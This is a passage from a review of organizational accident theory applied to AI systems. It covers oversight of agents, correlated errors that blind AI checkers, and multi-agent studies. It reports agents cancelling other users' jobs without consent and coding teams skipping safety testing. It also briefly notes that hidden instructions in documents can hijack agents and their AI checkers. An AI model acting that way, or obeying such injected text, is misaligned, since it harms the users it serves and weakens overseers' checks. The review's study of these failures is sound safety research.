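Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew about the hazards behind famous disasters beforehand and did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. This challenges the idea that the disasters came from unforeseeable interactions. Their examples include the Challenger disaster and Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. In another example, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX.

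On this view, safety depends on who gains from ignoring a warning and who is held accountable for it, which loosening the organization would not address. An independent risk department is of little use if executives can rewrite its findings.

Kroll and colleagues' evidence calls for some caution because it comes from disasters that have already happened. Perrow observed that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident, while nobody examines the plants where the same conditions did no harm. Many organizations may have ignored similar warnings without disaster, either because they were lucky or because they were right to ignore them. But this doubt hardly applies to Challenger, because the engineers objected to that specific launch the night before.

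Powell and Kleiner could answer that incentives affect whether anyone fixes a known hazard, while coupling affects how far the damage spreads if nobody does. In Kroll and colleagues' own example, a badly formatted update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Sending the update to a few machines first would have limited the harm, whatever the company's incentives. Powell and Kleiner also have a separate principle about holding stakeholders accountable, so they need not claim that loose coupling is enough by itself.

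The risk audit and oversight group is the strongest of Powell and Kleiner's remedies, provided that it has real power. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the other participants regarded the dissent as a formality. They argue that critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The organization also has to agree beforehand that certain objections will be decisive.

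They find a working example in site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. If a service exceeds it, the company delays new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but engineers have deliberately made this difficult, and it requires a review afterwards. Such a rule might have helped at NASA, where the engineers instead had to argue their case from scratch on the eve of the launch. Kroll and colleagues warn, however, that companies accept error budgets partly because outages hurt business. Where safety and profit conflict, they expect that pressure will have to come from outside, for example from regulators.

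### Does decentralizing add complexity?

Another objection is that loosening an organization may only replace one danger with another. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that decentralization reduces coupling but increases complexity, and that centralization does the reverse. A company that gives its branches more freedom gains time to contain a failure, but it becomes harder to understand because the branches do things in different ways.

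In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq, in clear weather and with no enemy action nearby. Scott Snook, who taught at West Point, found no major failure that explained it. Over three years of safe daily operations, the fighter pilots, the helicopter crews and the crew of the radar plane overhead had each adapted the written procedures in small, sensible ways, which Snook called "practical drift". Each group's habits worked well on their own but conflicted on the day the groups had to coordinate closely. Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that an organization whose groups have drifted apart in this way is badly prepared when a situation suddenly requires tight coupling.

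This is the best case against looser organizations, because the looseness contributed to the deaths. Powell and Kleiner's remedies partly answer it, since they combine autonomy with regular meetings, which might have revealed that the groups were following different procedures. Joint exercises would probably reveal such differences more reliably, because people often do not notice that their own habits have changed.

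The trade-off between complexity and coupling also does not always hold. Williams and Yampolskiy present it as part of Perrow's theory, but Perrow wrote that better organization and technology had reduced both in air traffic control. Controllers work separately but follow the same rules when an aircraft passes from one sector to the next. Decentralizing adds complexity when the units keep affecting one another in ways that nobody has defined. Powell and Kleiner's advice to let every part operate autonomously should therefore include standardizing how the parts interact. Williams and Yampolskiy describe something similar in high-reliability organizations, which decentralize decisions but keep policy and culture uniform.

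### Military software accidents

In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, tested both theories against three software accidents and one success in the US military. He used investigation reports, declassified documents and interviews with people who had built and tested the systems. For each case, he asked which explanation best fitted the events: unexpected interactions, as Perrow's theory predicts; operators who failed to contain mistakes, as high-reliability theory predicts; or his own, that developers had consulted users too late.

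Ding deliberately chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the two older theories. Both theories explained part of each accident, but he thought they left out decisions that developers had made years earlier.

| Accident | Evidence for normal accident theory | Evidence for high-reliability theory | What Ding traced to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | The software may have given the airliner's tracking number to a plane that was landing | The crew had little experience of using the system under stress | The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending |
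| Patriot missile batteries fire on allied aircraft, 2003 | Radars close to each other produced false missile tracks | Inexperienced crews relied too much on automation | Known faults in telling friend from foe went unrepaired |
| USS John S. McCain hits a tanker, 2017 | Needlessly complex controls, in a crowded strait | The crew was tired and poorly trained | Touch screens replaced throttles without advice from the Navy's own specialists |

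The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending toward them. The ship's system had correctly shown it climbing. To tell whether a plane was climbing or descending, the crew had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, who was an engineer at the contractor and had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued for a display that showed changes in altitude directly. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours.

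In Ding's successful case, the Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, had built a flight-planning tool through repeated testing with users. When the tool faltered during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the unit worked with users and made fixes within 12 hours.

The study has clear limits. Ding was testing his own theory, all four cases are American, and the Kabul operation lasted only 17 days. He also did not count the systems that were built with little advice from users and never had an accident. But some of his evidence does not depend on hindsight. Government auditors criticized the testing of the Vincennes's combat system based on interviews they finished months before the ship shot down the airliner.

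Ding wants developers and users to work more closely together, which is compatible with loose coupling as Orton and Weick define it. In their terms, the contractors and the crews were decoupled because they barely responded to each other, while Kessel Run and its users were loosely coupled. Powell and Kleiner's advice to communicate freely and meet regularly therefore still holds, if companies extend it to their suppliers and start before the design is fixed. Their advice to find additional vendors would not have helped if the new vendors had consulted the crews just as little.

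The McCain collision, which killed ten sailors, shows how local autonomy can be dangerous. The ship's commander did not understand some of the automated functions, so he habitually ran the navigation system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. In that mode, crew members at different stations could take over the steering, and they lost track of who controlled which propeller. The freedom to work around procedures, which high-reliability researchers count as a strength, made an accident more likely here. Operators can use that freedom safely only if they understand the system and know who is in control.

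## Whether modular, interruptible AI limits failures

Powell and Kleiner recommend looser organizations but say little about how to build the AI itself. Other researchers proposed most of the designs that divide an AI system into modules, put checks between the modules, or pause the system for approval. Some of these researchers started from Perrow's theory, and others wanted AI systems to make fewer mistakes.

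### From single models to teams of agents

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas thought it plausible that many uses of AI would be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. AI systems are opaque, so people may not recognize a near miss and learn from it. Many act too fast for anyone to intervene. Their developers and operators also have goals other than safety, and in trading or war, competition pushes them to make the systems even faster.

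Maas made an exception for systems whose output takes effect slowly. A court that consults an algorithm about a sentence still decides slowly enough that someone can notice an error before it does harm. His remedies, which he called largely speculative, included reducing coupling or opacity, limiting a system's speed and autonomy outside its intended setting, and encouraging varied designs so that one flaw does not disable every system. Like Perrow, he distrusted added safeguards, partly because people who trust an automatic monitor may take greater risks.

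In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues did not yet consider AI models tightly coupled, but they noticed that the models lacked some internal checks that older programs had. Older translation programs worked in stages, such as labeling the parts of speech and then replacing the words, and a check after each stage could stop an error from going further. A modern program does everything in one neural network, without those checks. Bianchi and colleagues proposed a confirmation screen in a car partly controlled by a language model.

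Powell and Kleiner's judgment about coupling is now out of date. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) describe coding tools that come with teams of agents, AI programs that act by using software tools. The agents share a task list and message each other. Several people's agents can also add items to one shared food order. Agents that act through their users' accounts can immediately spend money or change shared files, so one model can quickly build on another's mistake. But dividing work among agents also creates handovers, where checks can be added.

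### What a check between steps is worth

Suppose five agents handle a purchase one after another, from reading the request to sending the payment. Each has a 2 percent chance of adding an error, independently of the others, and any error makes the final result wrong. The chance that all five get it right is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent, so the final result is wrong 9.6 percent of the time.

Suppose a checker after each step has one chance to catch that step's error. If it catches 80 percent of errors, only 0.4 percent of steps pass on a mistake, and the final result is wrong 2.0 percent of the time. But if the checker cannot detect half of the errors, perhaps because it misreads the same requests as the agent it is checking, then catching 80 percent of the rest stops only 40 percent of all errors, and the final result is wrong 5.9 percent of the time.

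| Checks after each step | Chance that a step passes on an error | Chance that the final result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 9.6% |
| One checker that catches 80% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| One checker that is blind to half of the errors | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| Two checkers with the same blind spot | 1.04% | 5.1% |
| One checker with the blind spot and one without | 0.24% | 1.2% |

A second checker with the same blind spot barely helps, and adding more like it could not bring the figure below 4.9 percent. This is common-cause failure, in which apparently separate parts fail at once because they share a weakness or dependency. The backup O-ring on Challenger had the same problem. Dividing a system into modules therefore does little good by itself. The benefit comes from the checks, and it depends on how much their blind spots differ from the agents'.

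### Language models often make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models choose the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

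The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't mean that one model would miss 60 percent of another's errors. Some wrong answers are also tempting to anyone. But the effect carries over to checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

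Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when models graded written answers without an answer key. A large model from the Qwen family accepted 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the small Qwen model 41 percent. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

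More recent evidence is mixed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment with twelve models and 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as checkers of other agents' work, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. A checker from another company is therefore worth having, but the two error rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

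*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a separate testing agent can inherit a misunderstanding by reading the programmer's code or explanations. Giving the tester only the original request avoids this problem, but two agents running on the same model may still misread the request in the same way. A different kind of check, such as comparing a payment with the bank's record, is less likely to share this weakness.

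Agents can also fail together without any of them making an obvious mistake. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their instructions, they tended to make the same choice. In 17 of 24 groups, every agent chose the larger resource, leaving the smaller one unused. None of the 24 groups completed all eight possible jobs. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, nine groups completed all eight, although the overall share of agents choosing the larger resource hardly changed.

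### Separate agents without a responsible one

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided a programming task into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents shared a folder but could not message one another.

In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, since treating enough patients would have cost at least $1,445 on average, so the agents had to choose a compromise. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs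 than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix it when they did. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but for much less of the gap in the news task.

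Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to have a coding agent act as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results.

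The study used only Anthropic's models, and treating fewer patients also helped a team meet the cost target. But the researchers compared each team with a single agent facing the same choice, so the cost target alone cannot explain why the teams gave up so much safety.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people. They built 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In all four settings, a single coordinator serving everyone did better than a team with one agent per user. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result when users shared the computing budget, while teams achieved 30 percent when they could exchange messages and 7 percent when they could not. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, another Anthropic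 model, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

Adding a lead agent improved every team that shared the computing budget, but it did not help with group orders. Letting only a lead check out worked about as well as running the failed orders again. The problem was that the agent placing the order often did so before reading another user's request. At the clinic, the teams needed clearer rules. With Opus 5, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3. The coordinator did not have those instructions, so this does not show that teams are better, but it does show that separate agents can coordinate well when their instructions are clear.

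#### How errors grow

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and a final step just joined their outputs, but 4.4-fold when a central agent assigned the work and checked it.

These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra effort poor coordination caused. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. On average, a single agent completed 46.6 percent of the tasks, centralized teams 46.3 percent and independent teams 37.0 percent. The growth factor also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

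Central checking therefore brought teams back to about the level of one agent, but took almost four times as many turns. Results varied widely between tasks. Centralized teams did 81 percent better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50 percent worse at a planning task whose steps depended on one another.

### Are these teams loosely coupled?

All three studies support the view that separation often makes results worse when nobody checks the whole or sets priorities. But they are weaker evidence against loose coupling, because most of the teams were not loosely coupled in Orton and Weick's sense. The independent agents in the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues did not respond to one another, so they were decoupled. Srinivasan and colleagues' coding agents also barely communicated, but their modules went into a single program, so one bad module could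 spoil the result. The users' agents in *Worse Together* had separate goals but shared a limited budget or calendar, so whatever one agent took was unavailable to the others. The agents in the latter two studies communicated loosely but depended closely on one another, much like the groups in the Zeebrugge ferry accident.

When agents shared a computing budget, the OpenAI and Qwen agents also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. This fits the claim that decentralizing adds complexity when nobody has defined how the parts may affect one another. A fixed allowance for each user would have prevented these interventions, though some of the budget might then have gone unused.

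None of the three studies deliberately broke one part of a system to see how far the damage would spread, which would directly test Powell and Kleiner's principle. The clinic setting provides some indirect evidence. Agents running on one OpenAI model sometimes stopped responding when they could not message each other, and 75 calls to them went unanswered. The callers included at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. The failures could do harm without spreading because no other agent took over the calls. In a loosely coupled system, another agent could have replaced the one that failed.

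### What a pause requires

An interruption point helps only if people have time to use it. A driver could confirm a new destination on Bianchi and colleagues' screen, but waiting for the driver to confirm braking could cause a crash. In fast systems, designers have to set limits beforehand, such as a maximum payment, or let an automatic check stop the process.

The person who decides also needs to see what the agent has done, what it will do next, and why. Otherwise, as Sviokla said of opaque models, they can only accept or reject its output.

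An AI system must also be safe to stop. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave both the old and the new database unusable. Designers can avoid this by having the agent prepare the whole change in a copy, then pausing it before the copy replaces the original. The best time to pause is usually just before the first step that nobody can undo.

Finally, someone has to be able to tell when the system is wrong and be willing to say no. Maas points to the crews of Patriot missile batteries, who sometimes approved the system's mistaken requests out of habit. He warns that a person in this position may serve mainly to take the blame.

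### How people approve and interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users.

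Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching and intervening, and it argues against rules that would require approval of every action. The conclusion is plausible, but the figures do not show that people interrupt at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and they also interrupted when the agent was slow or doing too much. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been unusual from the start. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer restrictions.

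A more basic weakness of frequent confirmation screens is that people stop reading them. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make agents safe. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's requests. That rate alone is not proof of carelessness, because a careful person would also approve 93 percent if that many requests were harmless. But in the purchasing example, a reviewer who reads only half of the requests catches no more errors than a checker that cannot detect half of them, and the final result is again wrong 5.9 percent of the time.

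Anthropic's data suggest that confirmation screens would be better reserved for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by many kinds of agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A system that paused only for those would request confirmation for about one action in 125, few enough for a person to realistically read each request. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and looked at each one in isolation, so it could miss reversible steps that together cause lasting harm, such as deleting a file and then its backup.

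The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong. It also does little against Willison's greater worry, malicious instructions hidden in a document the agent reads. An AI checker that reads the same document might follow the same instructions, which would be another common-cause failure.

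Some of the best evidence for interruption points comes from a pause that needs no human. For the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues added a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, then reran orders in which the team had ignored a user's request. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 73 percent of the reruns with the rule and 46 percent without it. For Sonnet 5 teams, the figures were 62 and 30 percent. The rule addressed a known weakness by giving the agent the information it lacked just before the order became final. Because the researchers reran only failed orders, the results do not show how much the rule would delay orders that would have gone well anyway.
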